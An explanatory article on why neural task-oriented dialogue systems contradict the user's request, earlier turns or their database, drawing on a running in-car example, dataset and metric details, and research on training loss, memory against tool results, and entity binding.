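# Why neural task-oriented dialogue systems contradict the conversation, the user's request or their database

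## Task-oriented dialogue systems and the three kinds of contradiction

A task-oriented dialogue system converses with a user to complete a defined task, such as reserving a table, finding a train or changing a flight. Early examples gave out bus times over the telephone, and many companies now run customer-service agents of this kind on large language models. Unlike a general chatbot, such a system has to answer from a database, so that it recommends only restaurants that exist and books only tables that are free. Since about 2017, researchers have built systems in which a neural network writes the whole reply, and these sometimes contradict the database, the user's request or an earlier turn of the same conversation. Researchers have offered several explanations, based on quite different kinds of evidence.

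The database is usually a table, called the knowledge base or KB. Each row is one record, such as a restaurant, and each column is an attribute. An attribute that the task depends on is called a slot, and what fills it is called a value. For example, "cheap" is a value for the slot "price range". *MultiWOZ* (Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes informable slots, which a user can set to narrow a search (area, price range), from requestable slots, which a user can ask about (a phone number). A KB value that appears in a reply is called an entity, so prices and addresses are entities as well as names.

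Take an assistant in a car. Its KB lists nearby places, three of which are these:

| Name | Type | Address | Distance | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valero | gas station | 200 Alester Ave | 2 miles | road block nearby |
| Willows Market | grocery store | 409 Bollard St | 5 miles | no traffic |
| Stanford Childrens Health | hospital | 899 Ames Ct | 5 miles | moderate traffic |

The rows and the accompanying conversation appear in *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2019). The conversation begins without error. The driver asks for the address of the gas station, and the assistant answers that Valero is at 200 Alester Ave. The driver then asks for directions that avoid all heavy traffic. The assistant finds another route because of the road block and puts it on the screen.

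### From a request to a reply

The older way to build such an assistant is as a pipeline of separate modules. The survey *End-to-end Task-oriented Dialogue* (Qin, Pan and colleagues, 2023) lists four: language understanding, state tracking, policy and language generation. The understanding module extracts an intent (wants an address) and a slot value (type = gas station) from the driver's words. The state tracking module merges these with whatever the driver specified earlier to produce the belief state. The system turns the belief state into a database query, which returns the Valero row. The policy module picks the next step, here to give the address rather than ask another question. The generation module puts that decision into words, in the simplest systems by filling a template such as "[name] is located at [address]".

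Both blanks draw on the same returned row, so the name Valero can only appear beside Valero's address. Qin and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason pipelines produce consistent replies fairly easily. They also found that a single row held every entity in 95% of the test replies about navigation, 90% of those about restaurants and 80% of those about weather.

The template cannot correct a wrong query. Suppose a driver asks for a gas station and the understanding module takes "gas station" for "grocery store". The query returns Willows Market, and the template produces "Willows Market is located at 409 Bollard St". This response matches the KB but not the driver's request. The survey's term for this is error propagation, because each module works on the previous module's output, including any mistakes.

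*A Network-based End-to-End Trainable Task-oriented Dialogue System* (Wen, Vandyke and colleagues, 2016) describes a restaurant finder built from neural modules. One module, the tracker, keeps a probability for each value of each slot, and the system queries its database with the most probable values. It then picks a matching restaurant at random and keeps it until it no longer matches. The network writes a sentence with placeholders for the values, and the program fills them in from the selected restaurant's record. Using placeholders in this way is called delexicalisation. It reduces the training data needed, since "Chinese" and "Indian" become the same token, and it means that the network never chooses an address. The better of two tracker designs reached 99.77% precision and 96.09% recall on the informable slots, so the constraints it reported were almost always right, but it missed about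 four in every hundred. When it misses one, the system can give a well-formed reply about a restaurant that the user may not want.

A fully end-to-end system drops the modules. The survey writes it as

S = F(H, KB)

where H is the conversation up to and including the user's latest turn, and S is the reply. There is no explicit belief state and no separate query. Eric, Krishnan and colleagues (2017), in *Key-Value Retrieval Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, store the KB as triples such as (Valero, address, 200 Alester Ave). At each step of the reply their network scores the ordinary vocabulary and every triple in the KB, and outputs the candidate with the highest score. The appeal is practical. Nobody has to label belief states by hand, and training tunes the lookup together with the wording.

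The price shows in the probability of a whole reply y, given the conversation x and the KB B:

p(y | x, B) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, B)

The network generates each word based on the words before it, so it can learn that the address after "Valero" should be Valero's. But nothing in the formula forces the name and address to come from the same database row. The 2019 paper's example of a failure is "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct", which is the children's hospital's address.

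A present-day agent combines parts of both designs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a page of the AI company's developer documentation, describes the loop. The developer declares a tool, say a place search with a parameter for the type of place. The language model emits a structured request containing the tool's name and its arguments. The developer's application runs the database query and adds the result to the conversation, after which the model either calls another tool or writes its answer. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, matches these parts to those of earlier dialogue systems: an intent corresponds to a tool, and a required slot to a required parameter. (The Model Context Protocol is an open standard, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, for connecting language models to outside software.)

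So the agent queries the database explicitly, as a pipeline does, but words its answer as freely as an end-to-end system. It can search for grocery stores by mistake, or receive the correct Valero row and write a sentence that doesn't match it. Placeholders help less here than they did in 2016. In *DARD* (2024), a system of several cooperating agents, the restaurant agent's instructions include the number of matching restaurants and the details of one. The language model has to write a delexicalised reply and also supply the values for the placeholders, so it can still introduce a wrong value.

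### User query, dialogue history and knowledge base inconsistency

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2021) named the three kinds of contradiction in *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD*, which presents a benchmark of replies that people and scripts deliberately made contradictory.

- User query inconsistency (QI): the reply conflicts with what the user has just asked.
- Dialogue history inconsistency (HI): the reply conflicts with earlier turns, the current query excepted.
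- Knowledge base inconsistency (KBI): the reply conflicts with the KB.

Their example returns to the Valero conversation, but this time the driver names Valero when asking for directions that avoid heavy traffic. The assistant answers, in effect, "I found a route to Willows Market, with heavy traffic." This reply is QI because the driver asked for Valero, HI because the previous reply concerned Valero and the driver has not changed the subject, and KBI because the KB lists no traffic for Willows Market. The wrong destination accounts for both QI and HI, and the wrong traffic information accounts for KBI, so the number of labels can differ from the number of mistakes.

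Formally, Qin and colleagues define the task of spotting these conflicts as

y = f([H, KB, uₙ], sₙ)

Here uₙ is the user's current query and sₙ is the reply being evaluated. H now contains only the earlier exchanges, (u₁, s₁) to (uₙ₋₁, sₙ₋₁). QI can be distinguished from HI only because H excludes uₙ. The function f is trained to evaluate replies, whereas the F above produces them. The output of f, y, has three yes-or-no values, for QI, HI and KBI in that order. The Willows Market reply gets (1, 1, 1) and a consistent reply gets (0, 0, 0).

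Each kind can also occur alone, though some do so more easily than others. "I found a route to Valero, and there is no traffic nearby" is consistent with the query and the conversation but contradicts the road block in the KB, so it gets (0, 0, 1). "I have set the direct route to Valero, past the road block" agrees with the KB and the earlier turns but contradicts the query, so it gets (1, 0, 0).

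An example of HI alone is harder to construct. The assistant's earlier statement about the address matched the KB, so any reply that contradicts it also contradicts the KB. The conflict must therefore concern something the KB does not contain. Suppose the detour is already on the screen and the driver asks whether the assistant has found a route. "No, I have not looked for one yet" properly answers the yes-or-no question, and the KB has no column for routes, but the reply contradicts the previous turn, which gives (0, 1, 0).

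A reply can also get HI alone when it is correct but an earlier turn was wrong. If the assistant had first claimed that there was no traffic near Valero, a later, accurate "there is a road block nearby" would contradict the history. HI means only that two turns conflict, so someone still has to check the KB to find out which is wrong.

QI and HI are also hard to separate when the user relies on context. If the driver asks only "how far is it?", a reader needs the earlier turns to know that "it" means Valero and that "Willows Market is 5 miles away" therefore conflicts with the question. Qin and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user asks for "the address" without naming the restaurant, and they label the bad reply as both QI and HI.

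### Inventions, omissions and outdated records

"Valero sells diesel" does not contradict the table, because no column covers fuel. It is an invention, a claim that the KB neither supports nor contradicts, and it may be true.

Whether an invented record counts as a contradiction depends on whether the KB is meant to be complete. *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs* (Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini, 2026) divides the constraints on a dialogue into linguistic, dialogic and domain constraints, and gives two relevant examples. In one, a system denies that there are any Italian restaurants although the KB holds two, and a single matching row is enough to refute that. In the other, a system announces three Spanish restaurants where the KB has two, which is less clearly a contradiction because a city can have a restaurant that the table lacks. The paper treats the table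 as complete, so any number stated in a reply must equal the number of matching rows. If the car's KB is read the same way, a second gas station at a made-up address contradicts it, whereas on a looser reading the station is only unsupported. Two studies that read the KB differently can therefore report different rates of KBI for the same replies.

A reply can also be faithful without repeating any value from the table. The 2019 paper by Qin and colleagues checked whether table rows supported a reply by matching entities. By this test, most of the weather replies that were not covered by a single row had no supporting row at all. In one example, a person replies that it is not rainy today, and the KB entry is "sunny". A reader can infer this from the entry, but a program that searches the table for "rainy" will not find a match.

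A reply can also fail by omission. If the driver asks for the address and the distance and gets only the address, the reply is incomplete but contradicts nothing. Two common scores help separate omissions from other errors. *BORT* (2022) defines the Inform rate as whether a system offered a correct entity, and the Success rate as whether it also answered everything the user requested. Omissions can therefore lower a system's Success rate even if it says nothing false.

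Finally, KBI measures whether a reply agrees with the KB, which may itself be out of date if nobody has maintained it. If a crew cleared the road block an hour ago and the table wasn't updated, "there is a road block near Valero" is false, but it is not KBI because it is faithful to the table. Conversely, a language model might have learned in training that a restaurant moved last year, and give the new address while the KB still holds the old one. That reply is KBI, even if it is useful to the user.

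### The datasets and the usual score

Most of the evidence comes from four dialogue datasets. In three of them, a person played the role of the system, a setup called Wizard-of-Oz.

- KVRET, also called SMD (Stanford Multi-Domain) or InCar, is the source of the Valero example. Eric and colleagues collected its 3,031 dialogues about calendars, weather and navigation. Where a dialogue uses a KB, the table is small, typically six or seven rows.
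- CamRest, from Wen and colleagues, has about 680 dialogues about 99 restaurants in Cambridge, England.
- MultiWOZ, from Budzianowski and colleagues, has 10,438 dialogues across seven domains, including hotels, trains and taxis. Later researchers corrected its labels several times. Version 2.1 is the most widely used and 2.4 the most stable, according to *A Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary Pipeline for Dialogue Understanding* (2024).
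- SGD, the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, has over 16,000 training dialogues in 16 domains. Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*, had two programs generate the outline of each conversation against SQL databases, and crowd workers then reworded it.

Experiments with end-to-end systems often attach a very small KB to each dialogue. *Multi-Grained Knowledge Retrieval for End-to-End Task-Oriented Dialog* (2023) reports using seven records per dialogue for MultiWOZ, a mean of 5.95 for SMD, and a mean of 1.93 for CamRest. With fewer than two restaurants per dialogue on average, a system has few records to confuse, so a good result on CamRest is weak evidence that it can handle a database of thousands.

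The usual score for these systems is entity F1, which compares the entities in a system's reply with those in a human reference reply. Precision P is the share of the system's entities that also occur in the reference, recall R is the share of the reference's entities that the system produced, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R), with the counts pooled over all replies. Suppose the driver asks where the gas station is, and the reference reply is "Valero is at 200 Alester Ave". The false reply "Valero is at 899 Ames Ct" and the true reply "Valero is 2 miles away" both score 0.5, because each contains two entities and shares only "Valero" with the reference.

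People do not score well on entity F1 either. When Eric and colleagues had a second group of crowd workers write replies for the KVRET test dialogues, those replies scored 60.7 out of 100. The key-value network scored 48.0 and a rule-based pipeline with templates 43.8, yet human judges rated the pipeline higher for correctness, 3.96 out of 5 against 3.70. *Constraint based Knowledge Base Distillation in End-to-End Task Oriented Dialogs* (2021) also points out that the score treats entities as a set, so a system that repeats a value is not penalized. A higher entity F1 may mean that a system contradicts the KB less often, or only that its replies more closely match the facts one crowd worker mentioned.

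## Explanations from how the models are built and trained

Some explanations of contradictory replies are based on the design of the models rather than on a study of their output. They involve the formula for a reply, the attention mechanism, the quantity that training minimises, or the way researchers grade models. Such arguments can show that a contradiction is possible, and sometimes that training barely penalises it, but not how often contradictions happen. Researchers have also measured how trained language models internally keep the fields of a record together, though mostly using artificial lists.

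### Writing one token at a time

The formula for the probability of a reply is the chain rule of probability, with one factor for each token (a word or a piece of a word). The chain rule applies to any distribution over sentences, so it neither forces the name and the address to come from the same row nor prevents it. It applies even to a system that always copies both values from one row. Once that system's reply begins "Valero is located at", the probability of 200 Alester Ave is 1 and the probability of every other address is 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about false statements in general and argues that producing one word at a time matters no more for a language model than for a human speaker.

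The result depends on how well the model uses the earlier words when it computes each factor. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with either "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model has to give them the same completions, and at least half of its output will be wrong. A trigram model would have the same trouble with "Valero is located at", because it would have only "located at" to predict the address from. Today's networks can use the name, the conversation and the KB all at once, so if one still writes the wrong address, the fault lies in how it uses them.

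### Attention over all the rows

Early end-to-end systems looked things up by soft attention. Eric and Manning (2017), in *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue*, describe how this works. Before each output token, the network computes a score uᵢ for every item i in its input. It turns the scores into weights and forms a weighted sum of the items' representations hᵢ:

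aᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ),  h′ = Σᵢ aᵢhᵢ

The attention weights add up to 1, and none is ever exactly zero. Eric and Manning's system attended over the words of the conversation and could copy an entity mentioned there instead of choosing a word from its fixed vocabulary. Qin and colleagues (2019) describe a trend in later systems towards attention over every entity in the knowledge base.

The network computes new weights for each token, so it can attend mainly to Valero's row for the name and to another row for the address. Suppose that, when the system generates the address, Valero's 200 Alester Ave scores 1 higher than the hospital's 899 Ames Ct, and everything else scores far lower. The two addresses then get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. If the system samples its output in these proportions, it gives the hospital's address to more than a quarter of such drivers. If it always picks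 the highest-scoring candidate, it gives the right address, but a small change in the driver's wording could reverse the order. Close scores are plausible here because both candidates consist of a number and a street, and only the neighbouring cells distinguish them.

However, the network has just written "Valero", and that word affects its internal state when it computes the scores for the address. It can therefore learn to give Valero's address a much higher score. Soft attention relies on training to match the name with its address, whereas a database query would guarantee the match. This is a good reason to expect some errors, but it isn't enough to estimate how many. Today's large language models also use soft attention, and they usually match the items in short lists of pairs correctly. A more direct test is to make the system select a single row first, as Qin and colleagues did with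 their KB retriever.

Eric and Manning's results give little evidence about why systems combine details from two database rows, because none of their four measures counts such replies. On conversations about restaurants, entity F1 fell from 69.7 to 67.1 when they added attention to a plain network. It rose to 71.6 with copying, and to 72.9 when they also marked the type of each entity in the input. These markers show that something is an address, for example, but not which restaurant it belongs to.

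### A loss that averages over tokens

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each token of the human reply:

L = −(1/n) Σₜ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, KB)

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A network that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

A network can have a low average loss per token and still get most of its replies wrong. Suppose the correct reply is "The nearest gas station is Valero and its address is 200 Alester Ave.", which has twelve tokens if the name, the address and the full stop count as one each. The KB also lists a second, very similar gas station. The network predicts the ten ordinary tokens perfectly, but it chooses the name at random from the two stations, with equal probability, and then independently chooses the address the same way. The ten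 ordinary tokens add nothing to the loss, and the name and address add ln 2, or 0.693 nats, each, so the average loss is 1.386 / 12, or about 0.12 nats per token. Of the replies the network generates, a quarter are right, a quarter give the name and address of the other station, and half combine the name of one with the address of the other.

Two other imaginary networks make useful comparisons.

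| Ordinary words | Entities | Loss (nats per token) | Replies that mix rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| certain | a coin toss for the name and another for the address | 0.116 | half |
| certain | a coin toss for the name, then always the matching address | 0.058 | none |
| probability of 0.85 for each word the person used | always right | 0.135 | none |

The network in the bottom row never makes a factual mistake, but it has the highest loss of the three because it spreads some probability over other good ways to word the reply. Someone who selected a network by lowest loss would choose the one that mixes database rows in half of its replies.

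Training does still discourage mixing rows, because a network that learns to match the address to the name halves its loss, from 0.116 to 0.058. If the people who wrote the training replies always copied from one row, a network that reproduced the distribution of their replies exactly would never mix rows either. (Some training dialogues do contain contradictions, which is a separate explanation.) The example therefore shows how a low loss and frequent contradictions can occur together, but not why a network would fail to learn the pairing. One plausible reason is a shortage of data. Eric and Manning had 1,618 training dialogues, and performance on whole replies got worse when they added layers to their plain network, which they took as a sign that the network was too powerful for so small a dataset.

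The loss also penalizes a reply that is merely different from the reference in the same way as a false one. In one of Eric and Manning's test dialogues, the reference reply asks whether the user is looking for an Australian restaurant, while their system asks which part of town the user wants. They consider the system's question perfectly reasonable, but it shares almost nothing with the reference. A network that gives such a question high probability gives the human's words low probability, so its loss rises just as it would if the network gave high probability to a wrong phone number.

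### Continuing from its own mistakes

During training, the network predicts each token from words that a person wrote, but in use it continues from words it has generated itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Kalai and colleagues list it among the causes that earlier work proposed for false statements, along with "snowballing", in which one error leads to more.

Suppose the driver asks for a gas station and the system begins its reply with "Willows Market", a grocery store. People rarely answer such a request this way, so the training data contains few examples of how to continue. If the system gives the store's address, 409 Bollard St, the reply agrees with the KB but not with the request, which is QI. If it gives a gas station's address, 200 Alester Ave, the reply contradicts the KB, which is KBI. The system can avoid both only by taking the name back. Otherwise, the mistaken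 reply becomes part of the dialogue history, and in the next turn a correct answer will conflict with it, while an answer that agrees with it will repeat the error.

Exposure bias explains well how one slip turns into several. The training loss can also understate the problem, because it only covers continuations of human text. But something else has to cause the first slip. The coin-tossing network above mixes rows even when a person wrote all the words before the address, so exposure bias plays no part in its errors. One could measure the effect of exposure bias by giving the same network a human-written beginning and one of its own, then comparing the entities that follow. Kalai and colleagues only mention the idea, and their own analysis covers any model that approximates a distribution of text, whether or not it generates text word by word.

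### What the model learned before it saw the table

A large language model has already learned facts in pretraining, such as a restaurant's address, and it can put these in a reply in place of the values in the database. This explanation applies mainly to recent systems, because the 2017 networks were trained from scratch on a few thousand dialogues at most and stored far fewer facts.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) measured how often 31 openly available models answer from memory when the prompt contradicts it. Each prompt contains a false statement, for example that London is the capital of Poland, followed by a question about the same fact. On average, the models gave the remembered answer in 30% of the cases about capitals, 58% of those about official languages and 7% of those about company headquarters. Larger models relied on memory more, with a rank correlation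 of 0.53 between size and the share of remembered answers, partly because they have more to remember. Many of the smaller models could not say who wrote the books in the test even when the prompt contained no false statement.

How often a model answers from memory instead of from the context also varies widely. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed only the form of the question, for instance to a sentence that opens with "Of course", the share of answers from memory changed by as much as 95 percentage points in a single model. Instruction tuning raised the share in one model family and lowered it in another. A figure from one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a customer-service agent with long instructions will behave.

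Capitals such as Warsaw are much better known than most restaurants. In 17 of the 31 models, remembered answers were clearly more common for countries that people often write about. If the same holds for businesses, conflicts with memory should mostly involve well-known hotels and chains, and rarely a takeaway that the training text mentions once. However, some models didn't show this effect, including the largest.

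Memory is also a poor explanation for "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct", because that address is in the table, in the hospital's row. To produce this error from memory, the model would have to have learned, by coincidence, the same address for Valero. As a rough rule, a wrong value from another row suggests that the model failed to keep rows apart, and a value that appears nowhere in the KB suggests memory or a guess.

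When a tool result conflicts with what a model learned in training, the model usually follows the tool. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, 542 factual questions, first without help and then with a tool result that was deliberately right or wrong. The four instruction-tuned models each kept an answer they had got right alone in only 6.5% to 17.1% of cases when the tool was wrong. When their own answer had been wrong and the tool was right, they followed the tool in 86.0% to 93.1% of cases.

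The second pair of figures is the relevant one for a business whose database is correct. At most 7% to 14% of the answers failed to follow a correct result. These include refusals and answers that came from neither the tool nor the model's memory, so memory's share must be smaller. A larger model, with 70 billion parameters, followed the correct tool in 96% of cases. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports a similar pattern without tools. Four of the five models tested followed a single passage of context between 94% and 100% of the time. Both studies are concerned with models that trust a false source, but the developer of a task-oriented dialogue system wants the model to defer to the KB, because the KB is the authority.

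The strongest models defer less to their tools. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) altered the web search results that agents received. On average, 14 models repeated a plausible wrong answer 68.0% of the time, and an unrelated one, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, 12.6% of the time. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 repeated the plausible kind in about half of cases, but only 33.3% to 40.0% of the time on questions they could answer without searching. Usually not repeating a search result that conflicts with known facts is good judgement in a web search, but it is KBI if the agent's job is to report what the KB contains.

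A booking database leaves less room for this than the web does. Yang and colleagues found that models adopted wrong results more readily for facts that change fast. Whether a table is free tonight is such a fact, and no model can have learned it in training. Memory may cause more errors when an agent doesn't look anything up. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes runs in which a coordinating model, working without a reasoning step, often stopped at a plausible guess from memory without checking it. The input then contains no correct value to contradict the guess.

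### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual ways to train and grade language models encourage them to state things they are unsure of. The first half of their argument is about pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They show that a model that imitates well will produce some falsehoods even if the text contains none. The proof turns the model into a classifier. Mix true statements with false ones, half and half, and label a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If err is the share of false statements in the model's own output, and err_class is the share of statements that the classifier labels wrongly, then

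err ≥ 2 · err_class − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| is the number of false ones. The term δ measures miscalibration at that threshold and is usually small after pretraining. For facts with no pattern, such as strangers' birthdays, the classifier can do little better than chance, and the bound on err approaches 1. The model does better on birthdays it saw in training. Even so, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

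The street address of a small restaurant is this kind of fact, but in a dialogue the address is normally in the KB, and a model that reads the KB doesn't have to guess. The bound matters when the lookup fails, the table has no column for the fact, or the model cannot tell which of several rows it needs.

The other half of Kalai and colleagues' argument is that the tests used after pretraining reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers simply as right or wrong, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a mistake. A model that is 30% sure of an answer therefore gains 0.3 points on average by giving it, and developers who tune models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess. This also holds for systems that can search, they note, whenever the search yields no confident answer. They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold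 t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of one half, a mistake loses 1 point, so the 30% guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average.

Entity F1 falls between these schemes. Suppose the reference is "Valero is at 200 Alester Ave" and the system cannot tell which address is right. If it writes "I can't find an address for Valero", it gives one correct entity out of the two in the reference and no wrong ones, so its F1 is 0.67. If it guesses an address, it scores 1 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong. Guessing therefore raises its expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than one in three. Researchers who choose between dialogue systems by this score will favour some guessing, though less than if they graded each answer only as right or wrong.

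Varlamov and colleagues tested directly how models behave when a lookup fails, by giving them an error message in place of a result. The four instruction-tuned models declined to answer in 73.9% to 99.5% of cases, and the larger model in only 44%. The rate also varied with the kind of error. One model declined 89% of the time when told the service was unavailable, but 43% of the time after a timeout message. So models do sometimes answer without data, but these figures cannot show that benchmarks cause this. That would require training the same model under both grading schemes and comparing the results.

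### How language models keep the fields of a record together

A model that reads a table as text has to represent that Valero is at 200 Alester Ave and the hospital is at 899 Ames Ct. Researchers call this binding. The arguments about separate choices and soft attention depend on binding being fragile. Researchers can study it by altering a model's internal activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token.

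Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models passages such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asked where one of them lives. They proposed that the model adds a kind of tag, a binding identifier, to the activations of each item. For the k-th pair, the activation for an attribute a would be

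f(a) + b(k)

where f(a) represents the attribute itself and b(k) is a tag that depends only on k. Names carry matching tags. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches hers.

If this is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over many passages, then added it to the activations of one attribute and subtracted it from those of the other. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the second. When they swapped the tags of both the names and the attributes, so that these matched again, accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. Using random vectors instead changed almost nothing. The text was the same throughout, so a fault in the tags alone can make a model pair a name with the wrong attribute. *What drives the emergence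 of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) applies a similar swap to the activations at the question, again with two pairs.

Two pairs are fewer than most tables have rows. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to twenty groups and found that models combine three ways to retrieve an item. In terms of the car's KB, they would be these:

- Positional: the model works out that Valero is in the first row and takes the address from the first row.
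- Lexical: it takes the address from the row that contains the word "Valero".
- Reflexive: it follows a pointer that leads directly to the address, and that it picked up by way of the name.

An experiment to separate them copied a model's activations at the last token from its run on one text into its run on another. In the first text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. In the text that receives the activations, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. If the copied activations carry a position, the second clause, the model will answer "jam". If they carry the name Ann, it will answer "ale", and if they carry a pointer to the answer, it will answer "pie".

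With twenty groups, position controlled the answer only at the beginning and the end of the list. In the middle it accounted for about 20% of the answers, and the lexical and reflexive mechanisms took over much of the work. The pattern recurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Gur-Arieh and colleagues then fitted a formula for the score Yᵢ of the item in group i:

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · [i = i_L] + w_ref · [i = i_R]

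The three weights w give the strength of each mechanism, and i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups the mechanisms point to. A square bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve, so the positional mechanism also raises the scores of neighbouring groups, and the curve is widest for groups in the middle. The formula's predictions matched those of one model with an average score of 0.95, where 1 means identical distributions. A version with only the positional mechanism, pointing to exactly one group, scored 0.44, which is worse than treating all groups as equally likely.

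The bell curve suggests a specific way that dialogue systems could mix up rows. If the sharper lexical and reflexive signals fail, the model has only an approximate position in the list to go on and may take a value from the row above or below. Mixed rows should then be more common in the middle of long tables, and the wrong value should tend to come from a nearby row. Comparing bad replies with the tables behind them would test this. The usual benchmarks are less suitable for this test because many of their dialogues come with seven records or fewer, and the positional mechanism weakens as the list grows.

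The 20% comes from an experiment that forces the mechanisms to point to different rows, so it should not be read as an error rate. In an ordinary list they all point to the same row, and when Gur-Arieh and colleagues made two of them point to the same item, the model consistently gave that item. Distance may cause more trouble in practice. When the researchers put filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in all, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. A long conversation can likewise separate a tool result from the question that depends on it, although these experiments did not test conversations.

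Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, studied what happens when binding fails. They gave 16 open models eight names, each paired with a task, then 64 random tokens as a distraction, and then asked for one name's task. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to find the correct task. When the model answered wrongly, the probe was still right in 29% of cases for the median model and 65% for the best one, compared with 12.5% for a random guess among the eight tasks. So in some of these errors, the right pairing was present in the activations but the model did not use it.

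They also tried to use the probe to correct the models' answers. When the probe and the model disagreed, they shifted the model's activations towards the probe's answer. In a separate test with six pairs, this raised accuracy in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average. But it also made between 3% and 36% of the originally correct answers wrong, depending on the model.

These errors came mostly from small or old models. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model in the study, answered 97.9% of the questions correctly and made too few errors to analyse. A capable model can evidently keep eight simple pairs apart despite using soft attention. If current agents mix rows with any frequency, the cause is probably something absent from these lists.

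These experiments leave out several features of real dialogue. The lists are synthetic, and in the three studies with reported results each item appears only once. In a real KB values recur, as when Willows Market and the children's hospital are both 5 miles away. Feng and Steinhardt, and Ravulapalli and colleagues, used single-token items, whereas a street address has several tokens, and a model can begin one address and finish with another. The experiments also don't include conversations in which the user changes their mind. This probably matters because Ravulapalli and colleagues treat tasks in which a later instruction overwrites a pairing as a boundary of their result.

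Work on agents also uses the word "binding" for a different error. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested agents on requests such as emailing Alex when there was more than one Alex. The agents always picked the right tool, but methods that acted without first settling the reference used it on the wrong person or record in 24% to 26% of runs. The study deliberately used requests that were easy to misread and counted any action on a truly ambiguous request as wrong, so the rate is a poor guide to errors on ordinary requests. An agent that makes this error picks the wrong row and may then report it faithfully, which is more like a pipeline sending the wrong query than like placing Valero at the hospital's address.

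### Black boxes

The opacity of neural models does not explain why they contradict their input, because they are just as opaque when the reply is right. They are called a "black box" because nobody can tell from their numbers how they arrive at a reply. Developers therefore cannot correct the line that produced a wrong address, as they could with a template. But Qwen2.5-14B is no easier to read than the smaller models that Ravulapalli and colleagues tested, and it hardly ever gave a wrong answer. An explanation of the errors has to identify something that differs between the models or inputs that produce them and those that do not.

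Transparent systems make mistakes too. A trigram model is a table of word counts that anyone can inspect, yet it chooses wrongly between "her mind" and "his mind" half the time. When a pipeline searches for grocery stores although the driver wanted gas, a developer can see the faulty query, but the system still sends the driver to a grocery store.

Opacity does explain why the fault is hard to find and fix. From the outside, a model that never encoded the right address looks the same as one that encoded it but wrote something else. The first needs better input or training, while the kind of repair that Ravulapalli and colleagues tried may work on the second. Ravulapalli and colleagues needed access to the model's activations to tell the two apart, and a company that rents a model over the internet usually does not have that access.

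## Experiments that change how a system reads its database

Arguments from a model's design do not establish how much each part contributes to its errors. A more direct method is to change the part that reads the database and see how the entities in the replies change. Researchers have done this since 2017, first with small networks trained on a single dataset and more recently with language models that read a tool's output. Most wanted to build a better system rather than explain errors, so they often changed several parts at once, and until recently nearly all scored replies by entity F1. Both practices make it harder to learn about contradictions from the results.

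### Copying and repeated look-ups

The copy mechanism that Eric and Manning added in 2017 raised entity F1 by 4.5 points. At each step, their network scores every word in its vocabulary and every token in the conversation, so it can repeat the name of a restaurant that it never saw in training. But the dataset is a poor test of whether copying matches a restaurant with its own address, because the addresses are made up and contain the restaurant's name, as in "the_missing_sock_address".

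Madotto, Wu and Fung (2018), in *Mem2Seq*, let the network copy from the KB as well. Their system stores each fact as a triple, such as (The Westin, distance, 5 miles), and represents it by the sum of the vectors of its three parts. A query vector q reads this memory in several passes, called hops. On each hop the system gives every item i a weight, forms a weighted sum o and adds it to the query for the next hop:

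pᵢ = softmax(q · cᵢ),  o = Σᵢ pᵢc′ᵢ,  q ← q + o

Here c and c′ are two learned vectors for the same item. On the last hop the system copies the object of the triple with the highest weight, for instance "5 miles". If the next word isn't in the memory, the system points to a special item called a sentinel and takes a word from its vocabulary instead.

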